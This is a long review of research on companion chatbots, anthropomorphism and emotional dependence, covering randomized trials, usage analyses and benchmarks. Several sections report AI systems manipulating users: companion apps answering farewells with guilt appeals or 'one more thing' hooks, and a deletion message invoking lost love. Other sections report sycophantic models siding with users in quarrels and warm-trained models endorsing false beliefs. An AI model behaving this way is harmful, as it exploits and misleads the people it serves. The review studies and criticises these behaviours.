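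Among people who played word games, those who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported a larger impact on their social lives, with a correlation of 0.33. Given the size of the groups, the difference between 0.33 and 0.52 could be chance. Attributing a mind to a word game seems unlikely to change someone's social life, so a more likely reason for the link is that some people give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about, or were keen on their task. This can't explain everything, because the link with helpfulness on day 21 was far weaker for word games (0.16) than for Replika (0.71).

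People's reports of being helped may also be wrong. Those who anthropomorphized Replika more did not have significantly better or worse social health on the separate 18-item scale. This isn't strong evidence that nothing changed, because the researchers had predicted greater changes in social health but reported correlations with its level. Someone's social health can improve a good deal and still be below average. With 78 people, the trial could also have missed a correlation below about 0.3.

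### The mediation analysis

Guingrich and Graziano then tested whether people who want company see the chatbot as more humanlike, and whether this in turn increases its impact on their social lives. They used mediation analysis, which splits the link between wanting company and social impact into a part that passes through anthropomorphism and a part that doesn't.

In scale points, each extra point of desire to connect went with 0.54 more points of anthropomorphism. Each extra point of anthropomorphism went with 0.30 more points of perceived impact among people with the same desire to connect. Multiplying these gives the indirect part:

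0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16

The direct part was 0.13 and the total was 0.29, so anthropomorphism accounted for a little over half of the link. The estimate is imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the indirect part runs from 0.03 to 0.33.

The researchers describe this as a key mechanism by which chatbots affect people's relationships. However, they randomized only whether people used Replika or played word games. They did not randomize how much company people wanted or how humanlike they found Replika, so both links in the chain are correlations, as they would be in a survey.

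The evidence for the second link is weaker. Desire to connect was measured before anyone had used Replika, but participants rated its humanness and its helpfulness in the same surveys, so the benefit could have come first. For example, a woman who rehearses an awkward conversation with Replika, then has it with her sister and finds that it goes well, may come to see the chatbot as a wise friend. Liking AI could also raise both ratings, since people who liked it at the start saw Replika as more humanlike and would probably be quicker to call it helpful.

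The word-game group gives another reason to doubt that the second link means that seeing a mind in Replika changes people's relationships. That link was 0.31 for word games and 0.30 for Replika, and it is hard to explain why seeing a mind in a word game should matter just as much. The chain as a whole failed for word games only because people who wanted company did not anthropomorphize the games more.

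The last step in the chain is how much people thought Replika had affected their relationships, mostly for the better, so the chain doesn't show what leads to dependence, even if it is causal.

### Vulnerable users and habits

Guingrich and Graziano expected vulnerable people to report a larger impact. They split the Replika group into 31 people with worse scores on loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and mental health conditions, and 47 with better scores. The two groups did not differ significantly in reported impact. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference. People in an acute crisis may also be unlikely to sign up for a three-week study with daily tasks.

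Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued, and 65 in each group replied. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had kept using the chatbot after the trial, and six were still using it. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had kept playing, and 26 were still playing. The companion chatbot was therefore much less habit-forming than Wordle and the other games.

This is good evidence that a few weeks of daily conversation with a companion chatbot don't make the average person dependent, but it is weaker evidence about the people critics worry about most. If one new user in 50 became dependent, a group of 65 would contain one or two of them, and they could easily be among the six. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion chatbot, whereas members of online communities for such chatbots presumably had. And continuing is a poor measure of dependence,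 since a dependent person might stop, and a person can enjoy a daily puzzle for years without any distress on missing one.

Other trials also suggest that people can become attached to a chatbot without becoming dependent on it. Guingrich and Graziano cite a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people had social and emotional conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT and 60 used AI as they normally would. Those who had the conversations became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and people who saw it as more humanlike tended to be more attached. In an older study, 118 people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks and liked it less over time. None of these trials was designed to compare chatbots that were more and less like companions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports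 a four-week trial of 981 people that did vary the voice and the topics of conversation, and it found no significant effects of those differences.

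## Do chatbots that seek a relationship make users dependent?

Surveys can show that people who see a chatbot as humanlike tend to depend on it more, but not which came first. In two trials published in December 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this problem by randomly assigning people to versions of an AI that behaved differently. In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom chatted with the AI every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 adults chatted with it once and answered more questions a month later.

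The versions differed in relationship-seeking behavior, or building a bond through expressed emotion, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. People who used a relationship-seeking version for a month were sadder when the conversations ended, relied on the AI slightly more and were more inclined to see it as a friend. It is much less clear that they had become harmfully dependent.

### How the researchers changed the AI's manner

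Kirk and colleagues changed the chatbot's manner by altering the model's internal calculations. Researchers usually use written instructions instead, but these are imprecise, since nobody knows how much warmer "very warm" is than "fairly warm", and users can sometimes get a chatbot to stop following them.

They used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and modify. It processes text in 80 layers, and each layer passes long lists of numbers to the next. The researchers computed an extra list, called a steering vector, and added it to the model's own numbers at layer 31. If *h* is the model's list and *v* is the steering vector, the next layer receives

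*h* + λ*v*

where λ is the dose. Each participant's AI had a dose of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Positive doses made it seek a relationship, negative doses made it distant, and a dose of 0 left it unchanged.

To find the vector, the researchers had LLMs write thousands of test cases, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more likely. If a user writes that her job interview went badly, an AI with the vector added might reply that it had been hoping for good news and ask how she feels. With the vector subtracted, it might just list ways to prepare for the next interview.

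The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional subjects or British politics, and gave some of them an AI that remembered earlier conversations. Most people noticed the memory, but it had no effect on most outcomes.

The main results compare the average of the two positive doses with the average of the two negative ones. They therefore describe the difference between a warm AI and a deliberately cold one, which may be larger than the difference between a warm AI and an ordinary one. The researchers also rated 100 leading models and found that recent ones clustered around the equivalent of a dose of 0.3, so ordinary chatbots aren't neutral.

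### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to have it). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this with AI.

They measured liking by asking people after each day's conversation how likable and engaging the AI was. They measured wanting by asking people each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They call this "separation distress".

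The table shows how much two of the changes raised ratings, in points out of 100: using a relationship-seeking AI instead of a distant one, and having emotional conversations instead of political ones.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking AI | Emotional conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
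| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Seeing the AI as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |

Relationship-seeking behavior had its largest effect on how people saw the AI and a much smaller effect on reliance. The topic of conversation affected reliance about three times as much as the AI's behavior did. The difference in reliance between emotional and political conversations grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Making a chatbot colder might therefore do little to reduce reliance if people continue to bring it their problems.

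The trial's "reliance" score is also milder than its name suggests. It includes both wishing to talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions and having used its information or acted on its advice that week. A participant who tried the AI's suggestion for calming down before a meeting would score higher, even if the suggestion was good. The trial didn't measure how often people followed bad advice. Weekly tasks tested whether the AI could influence people's moral views and donations to charity, but the researchers left those results for a separate paper.

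At first, people found the relationship-seeking AI more likable and engaging than the distant one. Its appeal faded over the month, while people who had the distant AI came to like it more. People in all groups felt less understood by the AI over time, and this decline was faster with relationship-seeking versions. But people seemed to want the AI more even as they enjoyed it less. Their separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with relationship-seeking versions.

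The rise in wanting is partly due to timing, though. It came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. Participants who agreed in the second week that they were sad the conversations were finished knew they would chat again on Monday, but by the fourth week the whole relationship was ending. Anyone who had mildly enjoyed the conversations might agree more strongly at that point.

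That can't explain why relationship-seeking versions produced more sadness than distant ones, because everyone faced the same ending. But it makes the upward trend look less like a growing craving. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that rising attachment and fading novelty occur in healthy human relationships. They are concerned because people felt less understood over time, whereas a good friendship would usually bring more understanding.

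### Why a moderate dose had the strongest effect

In this trial, most forms of attachment peaked when the chatbot's relationship-seeking was set to a moderate level of 0.5, and were weaker at 1. The moderate version was also the most engaging and the most likely to seem like a friend, and it increased people's intention to seek AI companionship the most.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that very intense relationship-seeking puts people off. An AI that expresses strong emotion or claims to have had personal experiences may remind users that neither can be real. A separate calibration study made the researchers more confident that the most relationship-seeking version hadn't lost its appeal just by becoming less coherent.

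The researchers found that models had become more relationship-seeking over the past few years. Recent models are close to the level that had the strongest effects, which makes the results more relevant to ordinary products. A company that tests its chatbot by asking people which of two replies they prefer would tend to choose the warmer one, because people are judging the replies on first use, when warmth is most attractive.

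The effect may peak at a different dose for other users. These participants were paid members of the general public, and someone who has downloaded an app to find a girlfriend may welcome declarations of love that would make these participants uncomfortable. The strongest dose was less effective on average, but that doesn't show it is safer for the people who seek it out.

### Number needed to harm

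The researchers also fitted trends to each participant's ratings of liking and wanting, then grouped participants by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

They treat the 23.4% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs that dependence was forming. To express how much relationship-seeking behavior contributed, they use a measure from medicine called the number needed to harm. It estimates how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be harmed:

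number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share harmed with exposure − share harmed without it)

Suppose, for illustration, that 21% of people with a distant AI show the pattern, compared with 25.4% of people with a relationship-seeking AI. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, or about one person in 23. If 23 people used the relationship-seeking AI, about five would show the pattern even with the distant one, and one more would show it because the AI seeks a relationship.

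The trial's own estimate was 20. It was 28 for emotional conversations compared with political ones, and 12 for emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking AI compared with political conversations with a distant one.

These numbers are less precise than they look. For relationship-seeking behavior, the reported p-value implies a 95% range from roughly 11 people to 150. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which check only for an increase and make it easier for an increase to count as significant. The p-value for emotional conversations was 0.037, but an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

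The bigger problem is calling the pattern a harm. Someone whose liking for the AI slips from 80 to 79 while her sadness rises from 10 to 11 would fit it. The researchers partly address this by also comparing the size of the changes, and they found that wanting and liking diverged more in the companionship conditions. But if people like an AI very much in the first week, their liking has further to fall, and sadness was rising for most people anyway as the study neared its end. Fading novelty and an approaching goodbye could together produce much of the pattern.

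"One extra case in 20" means one extra person in 20 whose ratings moved in opposite directions. No clinician assessed these people, and this pattern doesn't include what makes dependence harmful, such as failed attempts to stop or neglect of friends. It could be an early sign of dependence, but showing this would require following people with the pattern to see whether they later lose control of their use.

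### Saying goodbye

Because people's ratings can be misleading, the researchers also observed a choice. At the end of the study, they told participants that the AI's servers would be shut down. Participants could say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. The pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing extra.

Forty-four percent of participants said goodbye to the chatbot. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who didn't, so saying goodbye does seem to reflect attachment. But on average, people with relationship-seeking versions were no more likely to say goodbye than people with distant ones (p = 0.389).

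Goodbyes were most common at the moderate relationship-seeking dose, but also fairly common at the most distant dose. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people with the most distant AI were curious how it would respond. After the goodbye, 15.8% of them felt more negative toward it, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses.

Curiosity is a reasonable explanation, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results. If people had rarely said goodbye to the coldest AI, that would have counted as evidence that relationship-seeking creates attachment, so the actual result should count at least weakly against that claim. The trust game is a similar reason for caution about ratings, because humanlike design made a chatbot seem more like a person without changing how much money people risked on it.

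People who had used the AI for a month said goodbye more often than people who had used it once (44% against 28%). This could mean that attachment grew with use, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. After a month of conversations with the AI, people also have more reason to say goodbye out of politeness, even if they aren't attached to it.

Some commercial products pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to farewells with manipulative tactics such as guilt appeals or hints that the user would miss out. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population. An app can therefore keep people talking after they have decided to leave, which resembles wanting without liking more than a voluntary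 goodbye does. The AI in Kirk and colleagues' trial was available only until the study ended, so it had no comparable chance to keep people from leaving.

### Seeing a friend and believing in a mind

The trial is unusually good evidence that an AI's behavior can make people anthropomorphize it. Relationship-seeking versions raised ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11.0 points out of 100. They also raised belief that AI really is conscious by 4.9 points, on a score that combined questions about consciousness, emotions, self-awareness, pleasure and pain. Most people still believed AI is not conscious, and a single conversation with a relationship-seeking version had no detectable effect on these beliefs a month later.

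The questions were about AI assistants in general, so a month with one warm program slightly changed what people believed about the technology as a whole. The short video presenting LLMs as companions changed how much emotion people attributed to them within minutes, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether that change lasted.

None of this shows that anthropomorphism caused the attachment. The AI's relationship-seeking behavior could have made people see a mind in it and separately made them attached to it.

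Belief that AI is conscious rose roughly linearly with the dose, but attachment peaked at the moderate dose. This suggests that belief in a mind is not the main cause of attachment, since we would then expect the two to peak together. Belief could still contribute, because the AI's off-putting manner at the highest dose may have hidden some of belief's effect.

Seeing the AI as a friend did peak at the same dose as attachment, but this match is less informative because calling something a friend partly means being attached to it. Friendship ratings also settled after the first week, while separation distress kept changing. That difference doesn't rule out a causal role either, since a stable friendship can deepen attachment over time.

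Another difficulty is that the steering vector changed many things at once. It was built from examples that included both humanlike cues, such as expressing feelings, and efforts to build a bond, such as showing an interest in the user's life. A chatbot could do one without the other. It could say it is lonely but never ask about the user, or it could ask after the user's sick mother while making clear that it has no feelings. The trial can't show which of these chatbots would create more attachment, which a company trying to reduce dependence would need to know.

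### Wellbeing after a month

People felt slightly better (2.9 points out of 100) immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking AI than after talking to a distant one. This benefit shrank over the 20 sessions. By the end of the month, the two groups did not differ detectably in emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection).

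Any benefit of relationship-seeking behavior was probably no larger than 0.06 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.13 for social health. The results are also precise enough to rule out large average harms. People with a relationship-seeking AI said they would miss it more, but they were not noticeably lonelier, more anxious or more depressed than people with a distant one.

People who discussed emotional subjects for a month had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests that political conversations improved emotional health, while emotional ones left it unchanged. Kirk and colleagues therefore think the drawback of emotional conversations may be that they take time people could have spent on something more helpful.

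That conclusion depends on comparing two trials, and people weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. People willing to chat every weekday for a month may differ from people willing to chat once, even after the researchers adjusted for initial wellbeing. Discussing British politics also seems an unlikely treatment for low mood. Having a regular paid activity could have lifted people's spirits, and emotional conversations could have canceled out that benefit by keeping people focused on their problems.

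Averages could also hide harm to a minority. Kirk and colleagues report that lonelier people, heavy AI users, religious people, racial minorities and people who already liked the idea of a relationship-seeking AI were more susceptible to its influence. Loneliness may therefore affect how people respond to such an AI, even though it barely predicted how humanlike people found Replika in the trial by Guingrich and Graziano. With so many characteristics to compare, some of the differences could be due to chance. People who already liked the idea also made up 56% of participants across the two trials, so they are not a small vulnerable group.

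### Voice and topic in a trial of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, reports a comparable trial that varied the AI's voice. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned them to personal conversations (such as reflecting on what they were grateful for), non-personal ones (such as discussing whether remote work is productive) or conversations about anything they liked.

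None of these assignments, including the engaging voice, had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an earlier summary of the same trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported that voice was better than text for wellbeing when people used it briefly but worse with prolonged daily use. It also reported that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users. The revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so these earlier findings deserve little weight. The findings about heavy use were doubtful anyway, because people chose how long to use the chatbot.

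Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This could mean that heavy use does harm, or that people use a chatbot more when they are having a hard month. The trial had no group that went without the chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people better or worse off overall. In the Replika trial, a comparison group played word games instead, and using the chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness.

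Personal characteristics predicted outcomes better than the chatbot's features did. People more inclined to become attached to others tended to end up lonelier, and people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. Social attraction to the chatbot, roughly a sense that it could be a friend, was also associated with more dependence and problematic use. These analyses were exploratory and don't show cause.

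Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance, while Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of personal topics on dependence. The trials' designs may explain the difference. Kirk and colleagues had about twice as many participants and asked whether people wished to talk to the AI between sessions or had used its advice, both far more common than emotional dependence. They also changed the AI's manner in two opposite directions, while Fang and colleagues had a pleasant voice read out GPT-4o's usual replies. That is a smaller change, because those replies may already be as warm as most people want. Neither trial found a clear effect of the chatbot's manner on loneliness.

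### Emotional use of ChatGPT outside experiments

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions to see how people use a chatbot by choice, rather than as paid participants in a study that requires it. The researchers used automated classifiers to look for signs of empathy, affection or support, so that no person had to read the conversations. They also surveyed some users and compared their answers with features of their conversations.

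The vast majority of conversations contained none of these signs. Even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group showed them in a large share of their conversations. This group was significantly more likely than other heavy users to agree with statements such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend".

So in ordinary life, emotional use of ChatGPT is correlated with seeing it as a friend, at least among heavy users. As with other surveys, either could have come first. The analysis also doesn't show that these users were dependent, because people can feel affection for a chatbot without depending on it.

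Emotional conversations are rare, but many people may still have them occasionally. In a survey that Kirk and colleagues gave their British participants before the main trial, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so at least weekly. A teacher who asks ChatGPT for 300 lesson plans and confides in it once after a breakup would be among that third, yet only one of her 301 conversations would be emotional. The third could also include people who only chatted idly, since the question covered "social interaction".

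If one user in 1,000 were emotionally dependent, a chatbot with 100 million users would have 100,000 dependent users, but they would barely affect an average across all users. OpenAI similarly says that such a concentrated group is hard to study. OpenAI's analysis was limited to English conversations by adults in the United States, its classifiers could miss subtler emotion, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. The analysis also covers only ChatGPT, so it can't show how common emotional use is on apps that sell companionship.

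### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a companion platform where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and the proposed explanation is that these users spent less time interacting with other people. Kirk and colleagues similarly suspected that chatbots do harm mainly by displacing something better.

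A year is long enough for a habit to crowd out friendships, but four weeks may not be. However, nobody randomly assigned these users to keep or give up their companions, so something else, such as moving to a new city, could have both lowered their wellbeing and increased their chatbot use. The 12-month survey of the general population has the same limitation. According to 404 Media, it found that social chatbot use had a small effect on later emotional isolation, and that isolation had an effect of about the same size on later use.

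Only 37% of the Character.AI users returned for the second survey. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each kind of person was to return and adjusts the results to match. The correction works well only if its model of who returns is roughly right. For example, if people whose lives a chatbot had seriously disrupted were less likely to answer the second survey, the correction might not fully make up for their absence.

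Of those who returned, 108 (about one in four) had stopped using chatbots altogether. So some active users of a companion platform quit, but the survey can't show how many of the other 331 had tried to stop.

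## Which model behaviours lower the risk?

Kirk and colleagues changed a chatbot's whole manner at once, so their trial can't show which part a company should change. Other researchers have studied narrower behaviors. The evidence about users is strongest for flattery and for pressuring people to stay when they say goodbye. It is most limited for encouraging people to see their friends, which many critics would want a chatbot to do.

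| Behavior | Have researchers tested it on users? | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to stay at goodbye | Yes | Extra time and messages |
| Flattery | Yes | Judgement of a conflict, intention to return |
| Warmth | Yes | Closeness, sense of a mind |
| Claims of feelings or a life history | Mostly mixed with other behaviors | Attachment, belief that AI is conscious |
| Encouragement to see other people | Apparently not | Only how often models do it |

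None of these outcomes is emotional dependence itself.

### Pressure to stay at goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye to the chatbot before leaving in 11% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones. A farewell signals that a user is about to leave, and companies that earn money from advertising and subscriptions have a reason to delay them.

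The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 with each of six companion apps. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

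The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The audit can't show whether companies planned such replies, since a model playing a clingy character might produce them without being instructed to. But Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid them.

In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of six replies, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

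| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving, in seconds | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| It demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| It pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one. The reported increase of up to 14 times is so large mainly because people wrote almost nothing after a polite goodbye. The most effective reply kept them for less than an extra minute and a half.

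Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations where people kept writing, they said again that they were leaving, and many of them were simply being polite. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a bond with the user.

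These results are therefore weak evidence about dependence, since people also wait politely for strangers to finish a sentence. The tactic could matter more to someone who tries every night to put the phone down and fails, but nobody followed up with these participants to find out.

Of the five replies in the table, the one that most openly claimed emotional need kept people for the shortest time, and the one that kept them longest expressed no emotion. A rule against chatbots claiming feelings would therefore still allow the most effective tactic.

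Customers may not end the practice either. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people either one of these replies or a neutral one, then asked how likely they would be to quit the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after the neutral reply, 70 after the needy one and 74 after the arm-grabbing one, but only 43 after "one more thing".

Users can also face pressure later, when they try to leave for good. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, quote a message in which Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". This kind of pressure is the easiest of the behaviors here to give up, because users get so little from it.

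### Flattery

In AI research, "sycophancy" is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

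The researchers then ran experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half were randomly assigned a chatbot that took their side, and the rest got one that didn't. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers higher.

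This is good evidence that a chatbot's behavior can distort people's judgement, by making them surer of what they already wanted to believe.

The evidence about dependence is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The study measured dependence by asking people how likely they were to use the chatbot again for similar problems. The flattered group scored about 0.6 points higher, but people could also want to return to a chatbot because they found it useful.

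The comparison group is another difficulty. In an earlier version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers report telling the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore show the difference in effect between an approving chatbot and a condemning one. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. Most companies would not want a chatbot that scolds its users, and we don't know how much of the benefit would remain if the chatbot just asked what the other person might have felt.

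Two of the experiments also help separate the effects of flattery from those of anthropomorphism. Participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a single reply. In one experiment, with 804 people, the reply was either warm and humanlike or neutral and machine-like. Its style did not significantly affect how right people felt or whether they would make amends. In the other, with 801 people, the researchers varied whether participants thought the reply came from a human or an AI. This did not significantly affect those judgements either, but people were more willing to return to an adviser they thought was human.

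So flattery worked about equally well on people who thought they were reading a machine's output. Making a chatbot seem less humanlike might make people less keen to come back, but on this evidence it would not protect their judgement. The effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective, which fits the results of the population quiz.

### Warmth

Cheng and colleagues could change a reply's tone without changing its message, but a company that trains a model to be warmer may change the message too.

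In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations to be warmer, while trying to preserve the content, and used them to train five models, including GPT-4o. They then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

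The average increase was 7.4 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and tasks. It rose to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. For example, a man might write that he has had a miserable week and thinks antibiotics will cure his cold. A warm model is more likely than the original to agree with him. (The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tasks.)

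Retraining itself can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so warmth seems to cause the damage. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

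Nobody showed the models' answers to users, so we don't know whether people would believe the wrong answers and be harmed by them. All five models date from 2024, and later ones may handle the conflict between kindness and accuracy better or worse.

*Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Alessia Telari and colleagues in Italy on how users respond to warmth. In the first, 163 people chatted for eight minutes with a chatbot that was warm, factual or left on its default settings. Those with the warm version felt closer to it, had a stronger sense of belonging and thought it more capable of emotion. In the second, with 158 people, the chatbot's tone mattered more than whether it asked deep questions or made small talk.

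Warmth therefore raises anthropomorphism and closeness, at least for a few minutes, but Telari's team didn't measure dependence. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the factual one, which suggests that some ordinary chatbots have little warmth to remove. Making a very effusive chatbot only somewhat less warm could increase attachment, since attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial was strongest at a moderate level of warmth.

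### How benchmarks test these behaviors

A trial with users takes weeks, so developers and researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed tests they can run on any model. Benchmarks for companionship behavior all work roughly the same way. Researchers send a model messages that invite a certain behavior, and other models label the replies.

The simplest design uses single messages. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) began with 53 Reddit posts in which people described emotional experiences with AI companions. They identified behaviors such as naming the chatbot, confiding in it or preferring it to people. They then had three models write test messages for each behavior, 368 in all. One includes the line "I feel like you're the only one who truly understands me". Another model rates how strongly a chatbot's reply to each message shows eight traits. Four reinforce companionship: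 flattery or excessive agreement, humanlike claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. The other four maintain boundaries, for example by directing the user to other people or refusing a human role.

All four models the researchers tested in 2025 reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in between. Some labels are debatable, though. For example, follow-up questions can be labelled as attempts to keep the user talking, but good listeners ask them too.

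Single messages can't show how a model's behavior develops over a conversation, so *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* has one model play a user and talk to the tested model for five turns, in hundreds of conversations across eight scenarios. Three other models look for 13 humanlike behaviors in the replies, and a program counts first-person pronouns. The researchers also had 1,101 people talk to either a highly humanlike system or a minimally humanlike one, to check whether these behaviors are linked to seeing the system as humanlike. This checks only for anthropomorphism, so a model that shows few of these behaviors could still make its users dependent.

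The newest scores come from *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, October 2026), which tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on both benchmarks and on ELEPHANT, a benchmark for flattery. It compared the models with people who had given emotional support in an existing collection of conversations. The table shows how far the models scored above the human supporters, from the smallest difference to the largest. The benchmarks use different scales, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

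| Behavior | Benchmark | Models' score minus human supporters' score |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Multi-turn evaluation | 0.14 to 0.59 |
| Validating the user | ELEPHANT | 0.26 to 0.48 |
| Flattery or agreement | INTIMA | 0.40 to 1.19 |
| Keeping the user talking | INTIMA | 0.11 to 1.21 |
| Humanlike claims | INTIMA | −0.23 to 0.87 |
| Presenting the AI as better than people | INTIMA | −0.08 to 0.33 |

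All eight models scored higher than the human supporters on the first four behaviors. The comparison makes less sense for humanlike claims, such as mentioning one's own divorce, because these are true when a person makes them. Three of the eight models were also the judges, so they were partly grading their own replies.

Kwok and colleagues also found that what a user confides can change how a model answers an ordinary message later. A benchmark made of single messages would miss this effect. In one conversation, a simulated student told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then moved on to practical matters. Several turns later, the student mentioned having to find a project rubric, and the model advised what to do if searching for it set off another attack. Some users would find this caring and others intrusive.

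### Claims of feelings, and encouragement to see other people

A chatbot that writes "I missed you" or describes its childhood is making a false claim, or at least one it can't support. That may be reason enough to prevent such claims, but there is little evidence that preventing them would reduce dependence. Kirk and colleagues' trial didn't test them separately. Changing "I" to "the system" made no difference to how humanlike a chatbot seemed, and giving a chatbot a life story didn't increase donations in the small donation study.

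Models can already avoid such claims while staying friendly. When a user expressed romantic feelings in the INTIMA tests, Phi-4 replied that it was there to help but was not a person and had no feelings. Gemma-3 told a grateful user that the message had brightened its day, "in a manner of speaking".

There is even less evidence that encouraging users to spend time with other people lowers the risk. Kaffee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely of the four models to point users toward human relationships when they described the chatbot as a friend or lover. But when users wrote about grief, loneliness or mental illness, it was among the least likely to set any boundaries, while o3-mini set them more often. The researchers worry that models set the fewest boundaries when users are most vulnerable.

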